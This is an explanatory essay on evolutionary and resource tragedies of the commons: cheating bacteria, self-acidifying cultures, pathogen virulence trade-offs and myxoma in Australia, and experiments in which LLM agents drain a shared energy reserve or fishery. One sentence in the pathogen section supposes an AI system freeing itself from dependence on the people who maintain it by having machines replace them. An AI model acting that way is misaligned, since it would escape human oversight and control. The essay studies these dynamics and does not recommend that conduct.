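Laboratory bacteria have gone extinct in much the way the theory predicts. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. Only a small minority of the cells become spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells, according to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024). The cells must exchange chemical signals to build the mound. Some strains make too little of these signals and produce few or no spores by themselves. When mixed with normal cells, they use the normal cells' signals and turn a larger share of their own cells into spores than the normal cells do. Biologists call these strains cheaters.

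Fiegna and Velicer (2003) tested three genetically distinct cheaters, each against the same cooperative strain. According to the project's page, *MyxoEE-2*, each population started as 1 percent cheaters and 99 percent cooperators. The populations then went through five cycles of growth in a nutrient-rich broth, each followed by five days of starvation on agar plates. Some cheaters coexisted with the cooperators. Others became so common that few cells were left to make the signals, and the population crashed. The crash sometimes eliminated the cheaters while the cooperators survived, and sometimes killed the whole population.

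The history of one cheater fits selection without foresight. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* (2017) reports that the cheater descended from a normal strain and gained 14 mutations while evolving in rich liquid, where its ancestors did not need to form spores. After it caused a crash in the experiment, a single further mutation let it form spores again. The researchers named the new strain Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators, and its cheating parent could not exploit it. A crash can therefore favour cooperation among the survivors, if any cells survive and the right mutation occurs.

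Results from another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which cheater appears. When these bacteria live on the milk protein casein, they secrete an enzyme to digest it, and cheaters that don't make the enzyme can feed on what the others digest. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2024) reports that in a standard laboratory strain, such cheaters invariably invade and reach about 20 to 30 percent of the population, which only sometimes leads to collapse. But in all three experiments in *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2025), a different cheater started at 10 percent and spread until the population collapsed.

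The number of cells that start each new population also matters. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026) reports that myxobacteria evolved into robust cooperators when few cells passed from one round to the next, whereas exploiters persisted alongside cooperators when many did. A likely reason is that a small starting group often contains no cooperators for a cheater to exploit, so the cheater's descendants have to survive without them.

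### Bacteria that acidify their own medium

A population can also destroy itself just by growing. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a strain of the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1 percent glucose and a neutral starting pH of 7. As the bacteria multiplied, they secreted acids that lowered the pH to about 4, which is too acidic for them. They went straight from growing to dying, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

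To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added phosphate buffer, which limits changes in pH. The bacteria died out with 10 millimolar of buffer and survived with 100. At 26 millimolar, cultures that started dense died, while those that started sparse grew. When the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day, populations with intermediate buffering rose and fell, because a dense culture poisoned itself one day and left few cells to acidify the medium the next.

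Slowing the bacteria's growth could save them. Cultures with very little glucose survived, while those with more than about 0.2 percent were at risk. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt slowed growth enough to keep the medium habitable, but high doses killed the bacteria directly.

This kind of extinction does not require evolution, since a single strain died within a day without a mutant first outcompeting its neighbours. In the logistic model, outgrowing its food would only have made the population level off. This population also acidified its medium. The acid remains after growth stops, so the bacteria cannot save themselves by ceasing to multiply once the medium is too acidic.

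Evolution may still explain why the strain makes so much acid. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that a cell that consumes glucose quickly has an advantage over a slower neighbour, even if the acid later kills both. The deaths would then be a result of evolutionary suicide, but the experiments did not compare fast and slow strains.

The researchers also looked for the effect in other species. From 119 soil strains they picked those that changed the pH most, and tested 21 of them in a medium that bacteria could make either acidic or alkaline. Five strains died with little buffer and grew with more. Four others grew less well with little buffer, eleven showed no clear difference and one grew better. The researchers conclude that ecological suicide is common. The five strains are about a quarter of those tested, but the tested strains were the most likely candidates, and five is only about 4 percent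 of the original 119.

A population that changes the pH of its environment can harm or help itself. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, compared two species that make their medium more alkaline. *Pseudomonas veronii* grows best at a low pH, so it can drive itself extinct. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* prefers a high pH, so its cells help one another, and a population that starts too small dies.

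Some bacteria avoid the danger by responding to their own density. Ratzke and colleagues cite several *Burkholderia* species whose cells sense chemical signals from one another and change their metabolism in time to survive, while mutants that can't sense the signals die much as the *Paenibacillus* do. Other species can also help. *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms* (2025) reports that significantly more *Paenibacillus* cells were alive after 72 hours when a second species, *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, shared the plate. Soil contains many species, so tests on one strain in a flask may exaggerate how often bacteria kill themselves off in nature.

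### Why most tragedies stop short

Collapse is rare among the cases biologists have described. Rankin and colleagues list more than two dozen findings on possible tragedies of the commons in evolution, and only two are collapsing tragedies. One involves cheating microbes, and the other is a theoretical prediction for fish in which selection favours large males that are less fertile. In the rest, either something prevents the tragedy or the group survives in a worse state, which is called a component tragedy.

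Trees are an example of a component tragedy. A tall tree shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, but trunks take material that could have gone into seeds. If every tree were shorter, each would get as much light as before and could reproduce more. The forest survives because competition for light does not reduce the supply of sunlight. Rankin and colleagues suggest measuring the loss by comparing a group with one whose members all have the same interests.

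In the harvesting model, once intensity passes about 3.1, each new mutant leaves fewer consumers, but the population persists until intensity reaches 4.283, when it collapses. A component tragedy can therefore be an early stage of a collapsing one, and the size of the population may not show how close the collapse is. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial populations*, followed hundreds of yeast populations for 50 to 100 generations and found that cheaters hardly changed the density at which large populations settled but made them less resilient.

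### Survivors are a biased sample

If some species are more prone to ruin themselves than others, they will go extinct first. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had this idea in 1939, when he wrote that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted", because one that became too efficient might destroy its food and starve.

Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled how selfishness could lead to a species' extinction even when it would not do so on its own. In one example, individuals gain by fighting over breeding sites, and selection leads them to put 9 percent of their effort into fighting. If the species lives alone, its population is about 9 percent smaller than it would be without fighting. If it shares its resources with a similar species that does not fight, it goes extinct before fighting reaches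 that level.

They then simulated many species that differed in how much individuals gained from selfish competition. Selection within each species set the level of selfishness, and species whose populations fell too low died out. When each species lived alone, the median incentive to be selfish among the surviving species was about half its starting value. When species also competed with one another, it halved again. The median fell because the species whose members gained most from selfishness had died out, not because individuals had become more restrained for the good of their species.

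This helps to explain why living species seem better protected than the theory of evolutionary suicide suggests. In some social amoebas, for example, a mutation that makes a cell cheat also prevents it from forming spores, so the cheats cannot spread. Rankin and colleagues suggest that species-level selection may have favoured such genetic links. Because this selection acts only after species go extinct, it makes the surviving species safer on average but does not rescue one that is already evolving towards extinction.

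No one knows how often this happens in the wild. Most species that ever lived are extinct, but Parvinen and Dieckmann note that fossils rarely show whether a species caused its own extinction. The Irish elk is a popular candidate because of its enormous antlers, which males may have evolved to compete for mates, but Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues call the antlers' role in its extinction far from certain. Male lizards that harass females can make a population decline, but Rankin and colleagues class this as a component tragedy.

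To confirm a case in the wild, biologists would have to show that an inherited trait spread because it benefited its bearers, and that its spread, rather than weather, disease or hunting, then wiped out the population. They can show this in a flask because they control the food and the founding organisms and can repeat the experiment with a different strain. In the wild, they would probably need to have measured the trait for many generations before anyone knew the population was at risk.

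## Pathogens that kill their hosts too fast

A pathogen that kills its host loses the place where it lives and multiplies. Biologists long concluded from this that parasites must grow milder over time and that a deadly disease has not yet adapted to its host, a view now called the avirulence hypothesis. According to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, critics began to attack it in the 1940s, and experiments never confirmed a universal trend towards harmlessness.

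A strain becomes more common by infecting more new hosts than its rivals, and harming its current hosts may help it do that. The hypothesis instead assumes that selection produces whatever is good for the pathogen in the long run. In 1982 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May built a model in which harming hosts could help a strain spread, partly to explain data on myxoma, a virus of rabbits.

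### Spreading fast or lasting long

The model starts from R₀, the number of new hosts that one infected host infects when no one is immune yet:

R₀ = β(α) / (μ + γᵣ + α).

Here α is the pathogen's virulence, the extra death rate it causes, and β is the number of new infections per day from one infected host. An infection ends when the host recovers, at rate γᵣ, dies of the disease, at rate α, or dies of something else, at rate μ. The average infection therefore lasts 1/(α + μ + γᵣ) days, and R₀ is β multiplied by that length.

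If transmission (β) did not depend on virulence (α), the best virulence for the pathogen would be zero, and the avirulence hypothesis would be right. Anderson and May assumed instead that a pathogen cannot spread faster without doing more harm, for example because it has to make more copies of itself inside the host. They also assumed that each further increase in virulence adds less to transmission.

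A simple curve of this kind is β = c√α, where c is a constant. Quadrupling the virulence then doubles transmission. To find the virulence with the highest R₀, set the derivative of c√α/(μ + γᵣ + α) to zero. This gives (μ + γᵣ + α)/(2√α) = √α, and therefore

α = μ + γᵣ.

At this optimum, the disease kills infected hosts at the same rate as recovery and all other causes of death combined end infections. Half of all infected hosts therefore die of the disease, even though the pathogen is perfectly adapted to them. A 1 percent increase in virulence raises transmission by about 0.5 percent. It also raises the disease's death rate by 1 percent. Because the disease ends only half of all infections, this shortens the average infection by about 0.5 percent, which cancels the gain in transmission.

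If β is proportional to α raised to the power k, the share of hosts killed at the optimum equals k. A pathogen with k = 0.9 has the highest R₀ when it kills 90 percent of its hosts. If k is 1 or more, there is no optimum, and a deadlier strain always has a higher R₀.

The optimum also depends on how long the infection would last if the pathogen didn't kill the host. If hosts recover quickly or often die of other causes, the pathogen loses less future transmission by killing them, so the best α is higher. The sum μ + γᵣ works much like the discount rate of a fishery owner, who leaves fewer fish in the water when they value future catches less.

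Suppose recovery and deaths from other causes together end infections at a rate of 0.05 a day, and that a strain with α = 0.05 causes 0.4 new infections a day. The last column of the table shows how fast each strain multiplies at the start of an epidemic.

| Virulence α (per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection (days) | Share of infected hosts killed | R₀ | Early growth rate (per day) |
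|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.2 | 16 | 20% | 3.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94% | 1.9 | 0.75 |

While uninfected hosts are plentiful, the deadliest strain in the table spreads fastest, although it has the lowest R₀. It loses its lead as hosts die or become immune. Once only a quarter of the original number are still susceptible, the strain with α = 0.05 just replaces itself and the other three decline. Over time, selection favours the strain that can survive on the fewest susceptible hosts. That strain leaves fewer susceptible hosts than any of the others would, but not so few that it dies out.

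### Competition inside the host

The optimum above assumes that each host carries one strain. When several strains share a host, the host becomes a commons. Rankin and colleagues group high virulence in parasites with the overgrazing of Hardin's pasture.

Suppose two unrelated strains share a host equally. Each strain's transmission depends on its own rate of exploitation, by the same square-root rule, while the host's death rate depends on the average of the two rates. If one strain exploits the host 1 percent harder, it again gains about 0.5 percent in transmission. But the average rises by only 0.5 percent, and because infections also end for other reasons, the infection shortens by less than 0.5 percent. A strain therefore benefits from exploiting the host harder at every level of virulence, and in this model only the limit on how fast the pathogen can grow stops the escalation.

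For decades, most theorists expected strains that share a host to evolve higher virulence. Lively (2009) cites a 1996 model by Steven Frank in which having more unrelated strains per host selects for faster reproduction. But Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues describe a shift away from that view, because strains can compete in ways other than consuming the host faster. Some bacteria make toxins that kill rival strains, and the time and energy this takes can slow their own growth. Others release molecules that collect iron for every cell nearby, and cheaters that make none can slow the growth of the whole infection. In both cases, a mixed infection may harm the host less than a pure one. Whether sharing a host raises virulence therefore depends on how the strains compete.

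Selection within a host can also favour variants that never reach another host. The bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* usually lives harmlessly in the nose and throat and spreads from there in droplets. Occasionally it gets into the blood and then into the fluid around the brain, where it multiplies and causes meningitis. Bacteria there can almost never reach a new person, so their descendants die with the patient or when treatment works. For a few days inside one patient, selection can favour a mutation that helps the bacteria invade, although it contributes nothing to the epidemic. Bruce Levin and James Bull called this short-sighted evolution in 1994. Such mutations can keep arising in new patients without spreading between them, so a disease can go on killing people without any benefit to the pathogen.

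### Myxoma in Australia

Myxoma virus causes a harmless skin lump in its natural host, the South American forest rabbit. In the European rabbit it causes myxomatosis, which overwhelms the immune system. Australian scientists released it to control European rabbits, and from December 1950 it spread out of trial sites in the Murray Valley. The strain they used killed about 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected. Mosquitoes breeding in floodwater carried the virus across the southeast of the country within months. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* recounts that observers drove for days through country once full of rabbits and saw only occasional survivors. By autumn there were few mosquitoes and few rabbits left to infect, and the virus persisted mainly in isolated populations that the summer outbreak had missed.

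Within two years, somewhat milder strains had become dominant, even though people kept releasing the lethal one. To track the change, the virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues injected field samples into small groups of laboratory rabbits and sorted the viruses into grades. The table gives the grades as listed in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022).

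| Grade | Average survival of laboratory rabbits (days) | Share killed | When it occurred in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 13 or less | about 100% | The released virus; soon rare; found again in the 1990s and in 2012–15 |
| II | 14–16 | 95–99% | A small share from 1951 to 1980; some in 2012–15 |
| IIIA | 17–22 | 90–95% | With IIIB, most strains from 1951 to 1980 |
| IIIB | 23–28 | 70–90% | With IIIA, most strains from 1951 to 1980 |
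| IV | 29–50 | 50–70% | A minority from 1951 to 1980; found again in the 1990s |
| V | not applicable | under 50% | Few before 1980; found again in the 1990s |

The way mosquitoes spread the virus explains why the released strain became less common. Mosquitoes carry myxoma on their mouthparts from one rabbit's skin to the next, but the virus does not multiply in them. A rabbit is therefore infectious only while its skin contains enough virus. A grade I strain reaches that level quickly but kills the rabbit in less than two weeks. The grade V strain that Fenner's group tested never became abundant in the skin. Mosquitoes spread grade IV strains best, because the rabbits lived longer and their skin stayed infectious.

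The milder strains started at a disadvantage. A mutant that multiplies a little less should lose to the original virus inside the rabbit where it first appears. Mosquitoes also carry so few virus particles that they usually leave a rare mutant behind. The advantage of keeping rabbits alive longer was evidently large enough to outweigh the selection against milder strains within rabbits.

Grade IV spread best in the laboratory, but grade III dominated in the field, probably because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after each yearly outbreak and infected them with the same test strain. The share that died fell from 90 percent to 26 percent in seven years. A virus that ranks as grade III in laboratory rabbits would have acted like a milder one in these resistant rabbits. A simulation described in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*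 fits this explanation. Grade IV did best in rabbits without resistance, and grade IIIB did best in more resistant ones.

### The return of lethal strains

Highly lethal viruses reappeared in the 1990s. Kerr and colleagues later tested samples collected between 2012 and 2015. Three of the first five viruses they gave to ordinary laboratory rabbits were grade I, and every rabbit infected with those three died or had to be put down within 13 days.

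These viruses kill differently from the original. The rabbits often show few signs of myxomatosis, then collapse with fluid in the lungs and bacteria throughout the body. In an earlier experiment, antibacterial drugs extended the average survival of rabbits infected with one of the 1990s strains from 11.7 days to 16.1, but did not help rabbits infected with the virus released in 1950. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the virus evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin, which would keep a resistant wild rabbit infectious for longer. In laboratory rabbits, which have not evolved alongside the virus, the same ability may suppress the immune system so severely that bacteria multiply unchecked. They therefore doubt that modern virulence grades are comparable with Fenner's.

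When researchers gave the 1990s viruses to wild rabbits from the same period, about half or fewer died. So although the virus had become far more dangerous to rabbits without resistance, it was not wiping out wild populations again. PestSmart (2020) likewise puts the death rate of infected rabbits in Australia at about 50 percent and says that virus and rabbit are still adapting to each other. The square-root model also predicts a death rate of 50 percent, which stays constant as faster recovery raises the best virulence. But no one has shown that myxoma follows a square-root curve, so the match may be a coincidence.

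Kerr and colleagues call this history an arms race, and evidence from British viruses supports that description. Rabbits in Britain became strongly resistant in the 1970s, and viruses collected there later cause the same kind of collapse as the Australian ones, though the two groups share almost no mutations. The same change evolved twice through different mutations, which suggests that resistance selected for it.

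Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, dispute that the rabbits and the virus simply drove each other's evolution. They combined 36 trials from Australia and found that resistance rose quickly for ten years, levelled off for 10 to 15 years, and then rose sharply again. The second rise coincided with the spread of European rabbit fleas, which people introduced from 1968 onwards to carry the virus. At Quinyambie, a site too dry for the fleas, rabbits still had little resistance in the late 1980s. Quinyambie is only one site, and the trials used deadlier test viruses over time, but a pure arms race does not explain the pause.

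Cooke and colleagues think the pause had to do with food. After the first outbreaks, the few resistant survivors had plenty to eat and bred fast. As numbers recovered, rabbits overgrazed the pasture. In the late 1960s, a fifth of the young rabbits at Lake Urana survived myxomatosis but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger, so resistance would have been of little benefit to them. In *Problems with Fenner and Marshall’s method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, Cooke (2024) accepts that the virus kept pace with resistance by becoming more virulent, so the dispute is about what drove the evolution of resistance in the rabbits.

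Australia's rabbit population did not return to its earlier size. By one estimate from the early 1990s, numbers were perhaps 5 percent of their earlier level in farming areas and 25 percent in the rangelands. Landholders also poisoned rabbits and destroyed their warrens, so the virus was not the only cause.

### Local and wide migration

In Australia, nobody could vary how far the myxoma virus travelled while holding everything else constant. Benjamin Kerr (not the Kerr who studied myxoma) and colleagues did this with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, in *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen "tragedy of the commons"* (2006). They used plates with 96 small wells to grow the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with the phage T4, which multiplies inside a cell and then bursts it. A robot regularly moved part of each culture into fresh medium and carried small samples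 from well to well. In one treatment, samples moved only between neighbouring wells, while in another they could come from anywhere.

The phages evolved to be what the researchers called "rapacious" when samples moved widely, but "prudent" phages dominated when samples moved only between neighbours. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when the two shared a well, but prudent phages produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that a slower phage can produce more offspring because it lets the bacteria become numerous before it destroys them, and more bacteria produce more phages.

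An invented example shows why migration distance matters. A well produces 100 phages if all of them are prudent and 50 if all are rapacious. If both types are present, it produces 45 rapacious phages and 5 prudent ones. On these numbers, prudent phages do better on average if the two types share less than about 56 percent of their wells, and rapacious phages do better above that. Local migration keeps the share of mixed wells low, because phages arriving from next door are mostly relatives of those already there. A rapacious strain then mainly uses up bacteria that its own relatives could have used later, and it has few phages left to send to the next well. Wide migration lets it reach wells where prudent phages have left bacteria alive.

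Separate wells alone do not protect restraint for long, because a rapacious mutant that arises among prudent phages will take over its own well. For restraint to last, some wells have to empty and refill from prudent neighbours before the mutants are everywhere. This fails if wells refill too rarely, which gives the mutants time to take over, or if phages travel too widely, which mixes the strains.

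An experiment with another phage, λ, shows that restraint can also win without spatial structure. λ can burst a bacterium, or it can lie dormant in the bacterium's DNA, which the cell copies each time it divides. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* reports a competition between virulent and dormant strains in well-mixed cultures. The virulent strains became more common early on, when uninfected cells were abundant, but selection favoured the dormant ones once most cells were infected. This fits the earlier table, where the deadliest strain also does best only at the start. Unlike T4, however, dormant λ multiplies along with its host and does not need to find uninfected cells, so distance may matter more for T4.

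### Measuring the trade-off

The trade-off model depends on how transmission rises with virulence, a curve that researchers have seldom measured. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that models usually assume diminishing returns, but that few experiments have tested the assumption. If returns increase instead, the pathogen does best at the highest possible virulence. Small differences in the curve also change the prediction greatly. When virulence quadruples, transmission rises 2-fold if the exponent k is 0.5, 3.5-fold if it is 0.9 and 4.6-fold if it is 1.1. For these three values, the model predicts a pathogen that kills half its hosts, one that kills nine in ten, and one whose virulence has no limit. An experimenter would have to distinguish these cases using the number of animals that a few sick ones infect.

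Even virulence alone is hard to measure. Kerr and colleagues infected six rabbits with each virus. If one of the six survives a grade I virus, the measured death rate is 83 percent, which by itself would put the virus in grade IIIB. Fenner's use of survival times reduces this problem, but the result still depends on how resistant the rabbits are. When Kerr's team had to change suppliers, the new rabbits were partly resistant. One virus that had always ranked as grade I was now on the border between II and IIIA, and another fell from IIIB to V.

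It is also unclear which tradeoffs determine how virulent a pathogen becomes. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that theorists first explained myxoma's virulence by recovery, since milder viruses kill fewer rabbits but the rabbits clear them sooner. Evidence that virulence also raises the transmission rate came later. Death need not be the main way virulence limits a pathogen's spread. Patients who stay in bed meet fewer people, as *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* points out, so making people ill may reduce a disease's spread even if it kills hardly anyone. *Death is overrated* considers detection, which can reduce spread when people isolate or treat hosts that look sick.

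Researchers have so much freedom in choosing the curve and the penalty that they can fit the model to almost any level of virulence after the fact, and the critics are right that it rarely predicts a specific level in advance. The direction of change in myxoma is much better established. Milder strains replaced the lethal original in both Australia and Europe, and when researchers later released a highly lethal strain in Australia, the strains already in the field outcompeted it.

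### Pathogens that can spare a host

All of these restraints depend on the pathogen needing the host it is killing. Myxoma had no other host in Australia, and Kerr and colleagues note that this left no reservoir to keep unadapted, lethal virus in circulation. If South American forest rabbits had lived there too, mosquitoes could have kept carrying virus from them to European rabbits. A strain's success would have depended mainly on how well it spread among the forest rabbits, and killing every European rabbit would have done little to reduce its spread.

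A pathogen can also drive a host species extinct if it has a second host. A pathogen with only one host usually becomes rare as the host does, because infected animals meet healthy ones less often. The chytrid fungus that has helped drive some frog species extinct also lives on amphibians that tolerate it, so it persists when a vulnerable species becomes scarce. Dependence can similarly stop limiting the harm an optimizer does if the optimizer finds a substitute for what it depended on, as an AI system might if machines could replace the people who maintain it.

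Myxoma virus may be gaining a second host. In Europe it has exchanged genes with an unidentified poxvirus, and the resulting virus infects both rabbits and hares. *Genetic Characterization of a Recombinant Myxoma Virus in the Iberian Hare* describes the form found in Iberian hares. If the virus can persist in hares alone, a shortage of rabbits will do less to limit strains that kill rabbits quickly.

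A stage that survives outside the host weakens selection for restraint in a different way. The anthrax bacterium forms spores that can last for decades in soil, and it releases most of them from the carcass of an animal it has killed, so a host's death leads to new infections as well as ending the current one. Suppose that each host killed by the disease in the earlier table leaves spores that later infect ten others. R₀ rises from 4.0 to 9.0 for the strain that kills half its hosts, but from 1.9 to 11.3 for the strain that kills 94 percent, so the deadlier strain now spreads more. If each carcass led to only one new infection, the milder strain would still have the higher R₀, at 4.5 compared with 2.8.

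Spores still need a living host eventually, but they give the pathogen more time to reach one. If the host population takes five years to recover and half the spores die each year, 3 percent are left when the hosts return. If half die every ten years, 71 percent are left.

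## Language-model agents sharing a renewable reserve

An LLM agent, a large language model that acts over many steps, can read a warning that it is depleting a resource and act on it, unlike a virus that is running out of hosts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told groups of such agents that heavy use of a shared energy reserve would reduce how much it could hold later, but the agents still drained the reserve when energy was scarce.

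### The shared reserve

Each group consisted of four copies of one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent managed one user's electricity for 24 rounds, each a day followed by a night. During the day, an agent had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it could store in its own battery or add to the reserve. At night it needed 10 kWh but could cut up to 3 kWh of that. It used its own battery first and then requested energy from the reserve. If the requests exceeded what the reserve held, every agent received the same fraction of its request and bought expensive grid power to cover the rest.

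Even an agent that stored its whole surplus was 2.75 kWh short each night, so the group wanted 4 × 2.75 = 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled by the same logistic rule as the fish stock in the earlier examples, so the inflow peaked at r × 60/4 when the reserve was half full. The researchers kept demand fixed and varied r, which gave a peak inflow of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. In the last case, the group wanted 20 percent more than the reserve could replace in a round.

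The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted, without saying how long that was. It warned that drawing the reserve down heavily "lowers its future capacity for everyone, including you", but did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. Each round, the agents saw the reserve's level, its capacity and the expected inflow. They could not communicate and had no record of earlier withdrawals.

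Scarcity did not force the reserve to collapse. At a peak inflow of 9.17 kWh, the group had to save 1.83 kWh a round, or about half a kWh per agent, and each agent could switch off 3 kWh.

### What the agents did

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion with a "reserve gap", the average shortfall below half of the reserve's current capacity, expressed as a fraction of that half. If half of capacity is 30 kWh and the reserve ends a round at 15 kWh, the gap for that round is 0.5. A round that ends with the reserve at least half full has a gap of zero. The table gives each model's mean gap over ten runs. The last two columns give the gap for the calculated self-interested users mentioned earlier, with a discount factor γ of 0.90 or 0.95.

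| Peak inflow and demand (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Calculated users, γ = 0.90 | Calculated users, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 and 11 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 9.17 and 11, more reasoning effort | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 | 0.582 | 0 |
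| 13.5 and 16.2 (fast renewal) | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0 |

The gap changed sharply at the threshold. For each model, all ten runs with a peak inflow of 10 kWh had a larger gap than any run with a peak inflow of 11 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. More than 90 percent of the grid power the agents had to buy came in the second half of the run.

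In the fast-renewal runs, the researchers tested whether the agents had depleted the reserve only because it refilled too slowly. They raised r to 0.90 and increased demand to keep it 20 percent above peak inflow. The agents depleted this reserve even more severely. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell by more than three quarters. The gap rose slightly for GPT and Grok, but those increases could be chance.

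At the highest scarcity, Grok's results look like those of agents that request everything they lack each night. Under the published rules, and ignoring wear on the reserve, such agents would request an average of 1.11 times the peak inflow over the first 12 rounds, empty the reserve in round 14 and have a gap of about 0.58. Grok's agents requested 1.11 times the peak inflow, emptied the reserve in round 14 on average and had a gap of 0.576. Requesting everything does no harm when the peak inflow is 11 kWh or more, so the zeros at the top of the table are not evidence of restraint.

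Requesting everything yields less energy even within the 24 rounds. Agents that do so get about 145 kWh from the reserve. If they instead use the early surplus and then keep the reserve half full, they get about 220 kWh and still have 30 kWh left at the end. Grok's agents bought only 28 kWh of grid power per run, so they must have switched off most of the demand that the empty reserve could no longer meet, when it was too late for those cuts to protect the reserve.

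An empty reserve has no inflow, and none of the average trajectories recovered, but the agents could have restarted the inflow. If the four agents had switched off all their flexible demand, they would have had 1 kWh a day to spare between them. At the highest scarcity, adding that to the reserve every day would have brought it back to half full in about seven rounds.

### Rivalry, impatience or ignorance

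To test whether rivalry could explain the depletion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a case in which each user chose three fractions and kept to them: how much of its surplus to contribute, how much of its flexible demand to switch off, and how much of its remaining need to request. Using a kWh of grid power counted as twice as bad as switching off a kWh of demand. They searched for a set of choices in which no user could do much better by changing only its own.

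In these calculations, only rivalry and impatience together emptied the reserve. The last column of the table shows that rivalry alone was not enough. At the highest scarcity, the users' gap fell from 0.326 at γ = 0.92 to 0.038 at 0.93 and zero at 0.94. Impatience alone was not enough either, since a single planner choosing for all four users preserved the reserve even at γ = 0.90. One would expect this from Clark's result on sole owners, because a discount factor of 0.90 means a discount rate of about 11 percent a round, which is below the reserve's growth rate of 61 percent.

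The real agents therefore behaved like impatient rivals, but the models may not decide the way impatient rivals do. At the highest scarcity in the main runs, GPT's gap matches that of users with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92. In the fast-renewal runs, its gap is more than three times that of users with a factor of 0.90. A fixed degree of impatience would not produce both results. An agent that requests whatever it lacks, without considering later rounds, would also look impatient.

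*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a model of how LLMs play commons games. It includes separate parameters for the weight an agent gives to later consequences and the probability that it looks only one step ahead on a given decision. An agent can therefore care about the future and still fail to plan for it. In the same study, answers to standard tests of preferences did not consistently predict how an LLM played, so asking an LLM whether it values the future may reveal little about how it will use a reserve.

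The agents may also have overused the reserve because they didn't understand how it refills, and the prompt may have contributed to this. It described the daily refill as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is correct when the reserve is more than half full, but below that level the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties. An agent that took the sentence literally would expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest. The warning about capacity concerned a smaller danger, since the emptied reserves lost only about 5 to 7 kWh of their 60 kWh capacity. The agents could have noticed the expected inflow falling, but they had no record of earlier rounds to compare it with. Moxnes's human subjects also overused a resource because they misjudged how it regrows.

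Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish between limited planning, poor understanding of how the reserve renews, and failure to coordinate. They tested only one prompt and only groups of identical models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are also small, cheap models, and stronger ones may manage the reserve better.

### GovSim and the value of talking

Earlier experiments let agents talk to each other. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two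 other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

Most models of the time failed quickly. Many emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent an average of 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 percent. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results.

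Communication helped the more successful models. Four of them overused the resource by 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues stopped them from talking. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

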